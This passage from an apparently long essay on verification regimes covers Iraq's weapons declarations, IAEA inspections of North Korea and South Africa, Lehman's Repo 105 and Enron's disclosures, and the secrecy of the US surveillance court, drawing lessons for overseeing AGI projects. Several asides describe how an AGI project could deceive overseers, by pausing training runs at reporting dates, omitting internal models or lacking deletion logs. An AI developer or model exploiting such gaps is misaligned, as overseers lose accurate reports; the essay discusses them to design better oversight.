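| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures add up to within a kilogram in every row, although Iraq said it had destroyed the programme's records. Iraq acknowledged calculating the amounts used from its own estimates of how much agent it had produced. The Commission thought Iraq had then chosen the figure for lost peptone to make the balance zero. Iraq said burglars had taken most of that peptone from a school where Al-Hakam's staff had moved during the war, but the Commission had reason to believe nobody had ever stored any there.

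The Commission calculated its own minimum by starting with the imports it knew of, including more than 600 kilograms that Iraq had not declared. It subtracted what it had destroyed in 1996 and what Iraq said it had used or lost, but it did not accept the losses Iraq attributed to the burglary. This left about 2.2 tonnes. The figure was uncertain partly because the Commission did not know exactly how much it had destroyed. Iraq had opened many of the containers, and some had the wrong labels. The inspectors had destroyed between 200 and 470 kilograms of peptone, depending on how they read those labels.

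Small errors in accounting for growth medium mattered because a small amount can produce a large volume of anthrax. The missing 520 kilograms of yeast extract were enough to grow 26,000 litres, more than three times the volume Iraq had declared.

The missile balance worked much better. Inspectors accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, because the missiles all came from one supplier and the inspectors had delivery data and engine serial numbers. Anyone planning a similar balance for an AGI project's computing power should ask whether it can be tracked item by item, like the missiles, or only measured in bulk, like powder.

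Inspectors sometimes found evidence by chance. In July 1998 they found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and kept it for more than four years. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the Commission either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare the country disarmed. The Commission refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and reversing the burden of proof would make serious errors likely. Inspections ended that December.

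### The declaration of December 2002

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1441 required a new declaration, and on 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages. The five permanent members of the Security Council soon received complete copies, and on 17 December the ten elected members received a version from which the inspectors had removed details that might help someone build weapons.

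Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, gave the Council a first assessment on 19 December, 12 days after Iraq delivered the declaration. He had found little significant new information about the banned programmes and little new evidence. In January he described most of the declaration as a reprint of earlier documents. Experts who already knew those documents could manage a thousand pages a day, but an elected member of the Council without UNMOVIC's archive would have struggled to tell the new pages from the old.

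According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), the declaration, despite its length, omitted about 650 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had imported in 1988, even though the earlier Commission had complained of undeclared imports of about that size. In February 2003 Iraq acknowledged the purchase and said it had counted the medium among its losses.

Iraq also had to report regularly on industrial sites that the inspectors monitored. In these reports it failed to identify the supplier properly for almost 500 missile-related imports, and it often gave the source as the "local market" when the goods had clearly come from abroad. That label may have been true if a dealer in Baghdad handled the sale, and using it would then be an example of framing.

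### What became of the anthrax

By March 2003 UNMOVIC had found no sign that Iraq had resumed chemical or biological weapons work after 1998, though it had ordered the destruction of a missile that exceeded the permitted range. Its main concern about the older biological programme was anthrax.

1. Credible information indicated that in 1991 Iraq had about 7,000 litres more biological agent than it had declared, most likely all anthrax. Inspectors had also found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied ever producing it.
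2. Iraq admitted that about 3,400 litres of anthrax had remained after it filled its weapons. Together the two quantities come to roughly 10,000 litres.
3. Iraq said that it had destroyed the remainder at Al-Hakam in July and August 1991. This was implausible, because staff had been clearing the site of evidence since June, when they could expect inspectors at any time.
4. There was therefore a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

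The growth-medium balance could not confirm or refute this. UNMOVIC now estimated imports at about 43 tonnes and could account for all but a few percent. Growing 7,000 litres of anthrax takes about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, which is a third of one percent of the total and well within the margin of error.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. UNMOVIC had good reason to think Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax at the place and time it declared, but Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC allowed for this and asked Iraq for proof of any later destruction. In February, Blix also warned the Council not to assume that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for.

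President George W. Bush was less careful in his January 2003 address to Congress. He said the UN had concluded in 1999 that Saddam Hussein had enough material to produce more than 25,000 litres of anthrax, and that Saddam had not accounted for it. Inspectors had reached figures of that size by calculating how much anthrax the missing growth medium could have produced, so Bush was using a discrepancy in Iraq's accounts as part of the case for war.

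After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2004 it judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent too. Even with access to the whole country and to officials in custody, it could not document all of the destruction. The Group reported that people from the biological programme said they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it. If that is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's account of the destruction was false but wrong about what had happened to the anthrax.

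### Why a missing record proves so little

Missing proof of destruction looks the same whether the owner hid the weapons or secretly destroyed them. It is strong evidence of hiding only if an owner who had destroyed them would normally be able to prove it.

Suppose an AGI project says it deleted a dangerous model but has no log of the deletion, and its overseer initially sees a 50% chance that the project kept a copy. A project that kept a copy would lack a genuine log 95% of the time. If projects that do delete models lack a log only 10% of the time, the missing log raises the probability of a hidden copy from 50% to about 90%. But if this project would have deleted the model secretly, to hide that it had ever existed, it would lack a log perhaps 90% of the time, and the probability rises only to 51%.

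Iraq said it had secretly destroyed both weapons and records in 1991, and UN inspectors confirmed part of this by digging up the remains of missiles and bombs. Even if Iraq had nothing left to hide in 2002, it would therefore still have had large gaps in its accounts and little new to declare. Its long history of lying was a good reason to suspect it from the start, but did not make the gaps stronger evidence that it was hiding weapons.

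Punishing every gap as though it proved concealment also gives a project bad incentives. A project that has lost its records cannot clear itself by being honest, so it may invent losses to make the figures balance, as Iraq appears to have done with the peptone. Admitting an old lie is risky too, because it casts doubt on everything else the project has declared. Ignoring gaps would be no better, since a project could then benefit from destroying its records.

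An overseer can avoid both problems by penalising a project for failing to keep records, or for destroying material without a witness, as an offence in itself. A gap in the records would then justify further inspections, and the overseer would decide separately whether the project is hiding anything. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. If Iraq had complied, the inspectors would have had their own record of what it destroyed.

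## North Korea's plutonium report and the search for undeclared activity

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. Until 1991, inspectors worked one facility at a time, measuring the declared material in the declared buildings. Their measurements could show whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete, because nobody looked for material elsewhere in the country.

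The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) points out that Iraq had such an agreement and built a secret weapons programme anyway, some of it close to the research that inspectors were monitoring. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led IAEA inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War, as saying that inspectors had visited three or four buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre before the war. His team found a whole area there that no inspector had entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work.

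In April 1991 Iraq declared its nuclear material to the UN. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq listed only what it had already declared under safeguards. Inspectors soon located most of this material with help from Iraqi technicians, and "the initial omens looked good", as the IAEA Bulletin (1992) put it. The declaration did well under inspection because it covered only material the IAEA already knew about.

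Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA had been entitled to look further. Laura Rockwood, who worked on the agency's legal staff for 28 years, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the limit came from practice rather than law. She notes that the standard agreement gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all nuclear material. The negotiators also rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state reported. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that arose after the Gulf War. The drafting history favours Rockwood, but her critics can point to 20 years of narrower practice.

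### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months. According to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), it brought one into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, which listed more than the IAEA had officially known about, including a working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory".

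The laboratory was a reprocessing plant. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and to use it in a bomb, someone must dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korean officials said they had done this at the plant only once, in the spring of 1990, when they extracted about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. That is too little for even a crude bomb.

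Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, visited in May. When he asked whether North Korea had run a pilot plant first, officials said they had gone straight from separating a few grams in the 1970s to building the large plant. They also invited the agency to visit any site in the country, whether or not the report listed it.

### How a swipe can date plutonium

Inspectors wiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Even a few specks of dust can show when the plutonium was purified.

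Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. One of them, plutonium-241, gradually turns into another element, americium-241. Half of it changes in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has formed so far, so purified plutonium starts with almost none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate:

- After one year, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241.
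- After two years, there are about 10.
- After three years, there are about 16.

If the North Koreans had purified plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the dust should have dated from that spring. The IAEA's measurements instead suggested separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Dates alone do not prove that North Korea used more fuel than it declared, since technicians could have purified the same plutonium twice. A second test compares the share of plutonium-240 in the extracted plutonium with the share in the traces left in the waste. When uranium in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239. Some of that absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel is irradiated. Reprocessing does not change that share, because isotopes of the same element react almost identically. The two shares should therefore match if the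 plutonium and the waste came from the same fuel.

The declared plutonium and the declared waste did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. Somewhere there should be waste that matched the declared plutonium, and plutonium that matched the declared waste. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been used for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

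North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s had mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for differences between fuel rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

None of these tests could show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in ten kilograms. The hidden plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the main reactor. Albright estimated from intelligence and the inspections that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that such estimates might be too high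 because no one wanted to be caught underestimating.

### Two waste sites

The quickest way to settle the amount of plutonium was to find the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

American satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. One had a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. In later pictures, the site was covered with earth and newly planted trees and shrubs, and the road to it was gone. The nearby waste site that North Korea had declared was new and hardly used.

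The other was a building 50 metres long near the reprocessing plant. Early pictures showed two storeys and two trenches running from the plant, possibly for pipes. Later, earth hid the lower storey. IAEA officials visited in September 1992, before they knew about the pictures. Their hosts told them the building had one storey, and they saw only some military equipment inside. They had no instruments that could detect a basement.

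### The special inspection

Article 73 of the safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allowed a "special inspection" if North Korea's information was not adequate for the agency to do its job. But under Article 77 the agency could obtain access to additional places only "in agreement with" North Korea. If North Korea refused, the IAEA's governing board could declare access urgent and call on it to comply, but the inspectors had no power to enter without its agreement.

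The agency first asked for an ordinary visit under North Korea's standing invitation, hoping this would be less confrontational. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the report, so it could not ignore the pictures. It later offered to discuss how to protect military secrets. Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The board saw the pictures in a closed session and endorsed the request on 25 February without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

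On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement for refusing access. The board added only that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It could therefore act without proving that there was hidden plutonium or overstating what the samples showed. An agreement with an AGI project could likewise make refusing an inspection a breach in itself, whatever the inspectors might have found.

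The board reported the breach to the UN Security Council, which voted in May to "invite" North Korea to comply. China and Pakistan abstained. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

Another opportunity came in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. The IAEA wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, to find out whether they had been there since the reactor started in 1986. North Korea unloaded the fuel unexpectedly fast and offered samples only after the rods were in a storage pond. By then no one could tell where each rod had been in the core, which inspectors needed to know to interpret the samples. Conditions vary across the core, so a lightly used rod might be a recent replacement or might have spent eight years near the edge. The IAEA rejected the offer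 as meaningless.

The IAEA could do little on its own to punish North Korea. It suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The IAEA would not get access to the waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer estimated that this would take five to seven years or more, and concluded that the United States had decided to accept uncertainty about past plutonium production in order to stop further production. The project never reached that stage, and North Korea restarted its own reactor in 2003.

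The question is still open. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, consider whether waste samples could still answer it. The reactor shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, when North Korea may have replaced some or all of its fuel. The researchers simulated a tank containing the mixed waste of every fuel load up to 2018, once with a full replacement in 1989 and once without. Their method identified the correct history both times from eight isotope ratios. It also signalled when they had given it false figures for how heavily the reactor had used its fuel. The simulations assumed a measurement error of 5%, and real waste might be harder to analyse. Inspectors would also need access to the tank.

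### South Africa's records

South Africa concluded its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. The IAEA's member states asked Blix to verify that the inventory was complete.

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made the uranium. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency's team said these were not enough. South Africa then added accounting and import records, earlier calculations of missing material, and figures for the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years.

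The team began with a material balance for uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, and the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the amount that went in. The balance showed a discrepancy. The plant's managers had measured the depleted uranium poorly because it was worth so little.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and 460 of those kilograms end up in the depleted stream. A 5% error in measuring that stream would be 23 kilograms, close to the 25 that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, part of a video series by the American national laboratory PNNL, one of the inspectors says this is why they needed another approach.

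They used the operating records to work out how much the plant could have produced. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team went through many thousands of records of production, shutdowns and chemical losses, and concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. Further checks greatly reduced the discrepancy in the balance. South Africa had supplied the records, so they were not independent evidence, but it would have been very difficult to invent 15 years of logs that matched one another, the electricity figures and laboratory measurements of the uranium.

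While this work was under way, South Africa was also keeping its former bomb program secret from the inspectors. It had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them and melted down the uranium by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. Its declaration did not mention the bombs, and *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) explains that South Africa had no obligation to declare what the uranium had been for.

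Some of what officials told the team in 1992 later proved misleading. At Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, inspectors saw a metal building on a concrete floor, which officials described as an air force store and workshop. The team correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear test there, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for such tests. Officials also mentioned an abandoned plan for a "research reactor" near Mossel Bay. The later IAEA report describes a planned reactor in the same area that could have made plutonium and tritium for weapons.

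President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's bomb programme on 24 March 1993. Journalists and the African National Congress had been pressing the government about its uranium, and the Institute for Science and International Security notes that he acknowledged the effect of their charges. Officials had finished destroying the programme's documents the week before, on his orders.

South Africa now invited the IAEA to inspect the former programme, although its agreement did not require this. The agency audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the enrichment organisation and the bomb makers, and concluded that all of it had come back. It compared the serial numbers of surviving parts with logbooks, and visited every site it asked to see. Gaps remained because South Africa had kept no records of the ordinary uranium used in experiments or of how it dismantled its first device,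 and would not let inspectors investigate foreign suppliers. By September 1993 the IAEA considered its findings consistent with the declared scope of the programme, but it took another 17 years to formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

South Africa's 1991 inventory seems to have been complete, although it left out the most important fact about the uranium. If a reporting rule covers only a project's current models, the project could likewise give a complete account without mentioning models it had built and deleted.

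### The Additional Protocol

Special inspections had proved too confrontational to be much use. Kelley notes that the IAEA has hardly ever tried one, and prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can present as voluntary. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to make wider access routine. States choose whether to adopt it, and it adds three main things to the basic safeguards agreement:

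- **Wider declarations.** A state reports research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved, uranium mines, factories for items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. It also describes every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the rest of Tuwaitha.
- **Short notice.** Inspectors can normally obtain access within 24 hours, or within two hours to other buildings on a site where they are already working. The state may shield sensitive details, but must let them resolve their question.
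- **Environmental sampling.** Inspectors can take swipes, soil or water at the places they visit. Sampling across a whole region needs separate approval from the board.

UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion". The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes the 2010 conclusion, the first to cover South Africa. The agency had found "no indication" that the state had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities, so it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

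How much weight this deserves depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret plant. If inspectors would detect such a plant 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If they visit only declared buildings and would detect it 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. Blix acknowledged in 1995 that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. The conclusion also concerns nuclear material in a particular year, so it does not rule out a past or future weapons programme.

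Iran shows how quickly inspectors lose such knowledge when their access is cut. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it also suspended cooperation under its basic safeguards agreement. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, and the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stock. Satellites could show digging or trucks at a tunnel entrance but could not count the containers inside. Without new measurements, the agency could not verify whether the uranium was still there, had been moved or was under rubble.

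## Lehman Brothers and accounts that followed the rules

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one day. Like South Africa's uranium inventory, it can be accurate for that day and still leave out what the reader most needs to know. Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, shrank its balance sheet for a few days around the end of each quarter and then let it grow back. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Reserve, the credit-rating agencies and Lehman's own board did not know how it did this.

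### How a loan became a sale

Investment banks pay for much of what they own with very short loans called repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands over $102 of government bonds, receives $100 in cash, and agrees to buy the bonds back the next day for $100 plus a little interest. Although this is formally a sale, in substance the bank has borrowed $100 with the bonds as security, and accountants normally treat it that way. The bank keeps the bonds on its balance sheet, adds the cash to its assets, and adds the $100 it must repay to its debts. The extra $2 of bonds, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bonds lose value.

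In 2001 Lehman began using a repo variant it called Repo 105. Anton Valukas, the lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) that Repo 105 involved the same contracts, the same securities and largely the same lenders as Lehman's ordinary repos. But Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds, or $108 of shares, for every $100 of cash. The lenders did not usually ask for the extra security. Lehman offered it so that it could book the loan as a sale.

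The American accounting standard at the time, SFAS 140, allowed this only if a company had given up control of the securities. A promise to buy them back normally meant that the company had kept control. Under the standard's guidance, however, it kept control only if it had received enough cash to buy replacements. A company that received $98 for every $100 of securities clearly had enough. Lehman accepted worse terms, receiving about $95, and reasoned that this was too little to buy replacements. It could therefore treat the securities as sold, even though it would get them back in a week.

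The standard also required the bonds to be beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors if it went bankrupt, and auditors usually wanted a lawyer's opinion as evidence. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give one. The London firm Linklaters wrote an opinion under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary, that did not mention American accounting rules. Lehman's New York units then transferred their bonds to London so that the subsidiary could carry out the transactions for them.

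Booking the loan as a sale replaced bonds with cash on Lehman's balance sheet and left its reported debt unchanged. Lehman then used the cash to repay other debts, which reduced both its reported assets and its reported debt. Seven to ten days after the original transaction, usually in the new quarter, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back, and its balance sheet returned to its former size.

### What difference it made

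Rating agencies and investors watched a ratio called net leverage. Lehman calculated it by subtracting certain items, such as securities it held as collateral for loans to others, from its assets and dividing the result by its tangible equity, roughly the owners' money. The higher the ratio, the smaller the loss that would wipe out that money.

Until the first half of 2007, Lehman generally kept between $20 billion and $25 billion in Repo 105. Then investors began to worry about leverage, just as many of Lehman's property loans became hard to sell except at a large loss. The amount in Repo 105 reached $36.4 billion at the end of August 2007 and kept rising. Valukas gives these figures for the last three quarters that Lehman reported:

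| Quarter ending | Removed through Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

For May 2008, Lehman reported net assets of about $328 billion and tangible equity of about $27.2 billion:

- As reported: 328 ÷ 27.2 = 12.1.
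- With the $50.4 billion of securities added back: 378.4 ÷ 27.2 = 13.9.

At a leverage of 12.1, a fall of about 8.3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owners' money, and at 13.9, a fall of 7.2% would have been enough. The improvement since November was largely real, because leverage fell by about four points on either measure. But at each date Lehman was more indebted than it appeared, and by late 2007 its staff believed that no rival bank still used the device, so Lehman also looked better against its rivals than it should have. In a working paper on corrections to a closed balance sheet, Lehman's auditors, Ernst & Young, treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as material, and Repo 105 moved it by at least 1.7.

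Lehman's use of Repo 105 rose as the end of the quarter approached, from $24.7 billion on 30 April 2008 to $39.2 billion on 27 May and $50.4 billion on 30 May, the last working day of the quarter. Managers had ruled that the month-end figure should not exceed 120% of the daily average, but Lehman broke this rule at every quarter's end from mid-2006. Its treasurer said that management limited Repo 105 so that the bank would not come to depend on it. Valukas thought the limits made sense only as a way to avoid attracting attention.

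Repo 105 also cost more than an ordinary repo, so it is hard to explain as a way of raising cash. The day before the February quarter ended, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion in reductions and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

### The warning and the lawsuits

On 16 May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, wrote to senior managers about possible breaches of the company's ethics code. His letter complained of large balances that nobody could substantiate, but did not mention Repo 105. Lehman let him go later that month and described this as part of wider job cuts.

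Ernst & Young interviewed Lee on 12 June. According to one auditor's notes, he said Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the quarter's end and brought it back about a week later. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day. The committee had asked for a thorough investigation of Lee's allegations, but the auditors did not tell it about the $50 billion. In July they completed their review of the quarter's accounts without requiring any change.

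Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support a negligence claim against Ernst & Young, and claims for breach of duty against Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and three former finance chiefs. He was judging which claims were worth bringing and did not find anyone liable. Ernst & Young paid investors $99 million in a 2013 settlement, and other defendants, including banks, officers and directors, paid more than $500 million. In 2015 Ernst & Young paid another $10 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general. The SEC investigated Lehman but did not charge anyone.

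### The defence that Lehman followed the standard

Ernst & Young maintained that Lehman's 2007 accounts complied with accounting principles. The examiner's report gives this some support. A passage quoted by Institutional Investor states that accounting rules permitted Lehman to treat the Repo 105 transactions as sales, although the report's volume on Repo 105 leaves open whether they technically complied. Most of the securities were safe and easy to sell, so Lehman was not using Repo 105 to hide its doubtful property loans. It tried to include less liquid assets but found no lenders willing to take them.

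Valukas considered compliance with SFAS 140 irrelevant. Lehman knew that it would have to spend tens of billions of dollars within days to buy the securities back, and securities rules require managers to discuss known commitments of that size. Lehman also stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repos as loans, without mentioning an exception. In 2011 federal judge Lewis Kaplan let investors pursue the claim that the accounts as a whole misrepresented Lehman's leverage, even if each transaction met the standard. The defendants settled before trial.

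That year the American accounting standard-setter removed the test that Lehman had relied on, so a larger haircut could no longer turn a repo into a sale. This fixed one misleading classification, but companies could still cut their borrowing just before the reporting date. In 2010 the SEC had proposed that companies report their average and maximum short-term borrowing during each quarter, which would have revealed such cuts, but it never adopted the rule.

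An AGI project could use a reporting date or a choice of model version in the same way. If it must tell partner states how many chips it uses for training on the last day of each quarter, it can pause its largest training run that week. If it must report test results for its "most capable released model", it can leave out a stronger one that only its own staff use. Both reports would be true. Partner states could protect themselves by asking for the average and maximum number of chips in use over the quarter, and for a list of every model version that existed in that time, including untested ones.

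### Enron's footnotes

Readers could not have discovered Repo 105 from Lehman's published accounts. Enron, a Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, disclosed more. It said in its annual report for 2000 that it did business with partnerships run by one of its senior officers, and it identified him in another filing as Andrew Fastow, the finance chief. The annual report also disclosed that Enron had put about $1.2 billion of assets, including its own shares and rights to more of them, into new entities connected with the partnerships. Contracts with these entities had added about $500 million to its revenue.

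The contracts were supposed to protect Enron if its investments lost value. But the entities' ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. If its investments and its share price fell together, the protection would disappear.

Some outsiders became suspicious early. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that energy traders, including Enron, were booking large estimated future gains as profit before they received the cash. The investor James Chanos read the article, studied Enron's filings and began betting that its shares would fall. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* how exactly Enron made its money.

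The journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in his 2007 essay *Open Secrets* that readers of Enron's disclosures struggled to make sense of the information more than they lacked it. Enron had about 3,000 special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for a single purpose. Gladwell reported that summaries of such entities at other companies averaged 40 pages, so summaries of all of Enron's would have run to 120,000 pages. On this view, more disclosure would only have made the problem harder to find.

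William Powers's committee, which investigated Enron for its board in 2002, put more blame on what Enron had written. It found that the notes were obtuse and failed to explain the substance of the deals, and that Enron had not told shareholders that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

Chanos's testimony to Congress suggests that Gladwell was only partly right. Chanos said his firm had read the notes on the partnerships repeatedly and still could not work out how they affected Enron's finances. He had enough information to be suspicious, which is all an investor needs to bet against a company, but a regulator usually has to prove its case. The notes filled only a few paragraphs, and the bulk of the material was in the deals behind them, so readers needed a short account of what the deals did.

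### Why following the rules is not a complete defence

American courts had considered a similar footnote decades earlier. The Continental Vending Machine Corporation had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, Valley. Continental's president, Harold Roth, had borrowed about the same amount from Valley, largely to finance his share dealings, and could not repay it. Three of Continental's outside accountants knew this when they certified its accounts for 1962. The footnote disclosed that "certain marketable securities" backed Valley's debt, but not that about 80% of these were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would be worth little if Continental failed. The date of the accounts also mattered, because the balance Valley owed typically fell before the end of Continental's financial year and rose again afterwards. In the 1960 financial year, it peaked at $1.58 million in April and fell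 to $398,000 by the end of September.

At the accountants' trial, eight leading members of their profession testified that, apart from an error in the figure for the debt, the note was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles. The judge told the jury that such evidence could be "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive", and the jury convicted all three accountants. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (Friendly, 1969). Friendly reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, in which an accountant has no reason to doubt that the company's managers are honest. These accountants knew that the president was diverting the company's money, so they had to disclose the diversion.

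The ruling in *Simon* leaves rule compliance as evidence of good faith, and that evidence is stronger when a rule covers the exact point in dispute. Judge Friendly noted that the defence experts had relied on general professional judgment and could not cite a specific rule. Lehman could cite SFAS 140, but that standard settled how to book a transaction, not whether readers needed to know that the assets would be back the following week. The prosecution in *Simon* also had to prove that the accountants knew the note was false, but not that they gained from it.

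After Enron's collapse, Congress made senior officers personally answerable for company reports. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. This applies the half-truth rule to named individuals, so it does not cover every omission. The officers must also certify that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, which the SEC explained in 2002 means more than following accounting principles. Another section sets prison terms of up to 20 years for officers who wilfully certify a report that they know does not meet that section's requirements.

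Fuld and his finance chiefs signed such certificates for the reports that left out Repo 105. Because the certificates cover only what an officer knows, an officer can honestly sign a report that omits something he was never told. Fuld said he had not known about the transactions, but Bart McDade, Lehman's president from June 2008, recalled discussing them with him. The Act tries to prevent this kind of ignorance by making officers responsible for procedures that bring material information to them. Some of that information did reach Lehman's officers. Martin Kelly, the financial controller, told Valukas that he had warned two successive finance chiefs, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt, that Repo 105 had no economic substance and would endanger Lehman's reputation if the public found out.

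## US intelligence agencies before the secret surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) to rule on secret requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. The court usually hears only the government, because suspects who learned of a request could change phones or destroy evidence. Lehman, by contrast, had rivals, short-sellers and investors who had reasons to contradict it.

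Judges also approve ordinary wiretaps without hearing the suspect, but a defendant can often challenge the evidence later. FISA orders, which the surveillance court issues, have generally not faced such challenges, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). If the government leaves a fact out of an application, nobody else is likely to supply it.

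In a normal trial, each side may leave out what hurts its case, because the other side will bring it up. Lawyers who appear without an opponent have a stricter duty of candour. American professional rules require them to tell the judge every material fact they know, including those that hurt their case. The surveillance court's rules also require applications to contain all material facts, and require the government to correct earlier misstatements. These rules are strict, but in practice the government decides which facts are material, because only the government has seen the facts it leaves out.

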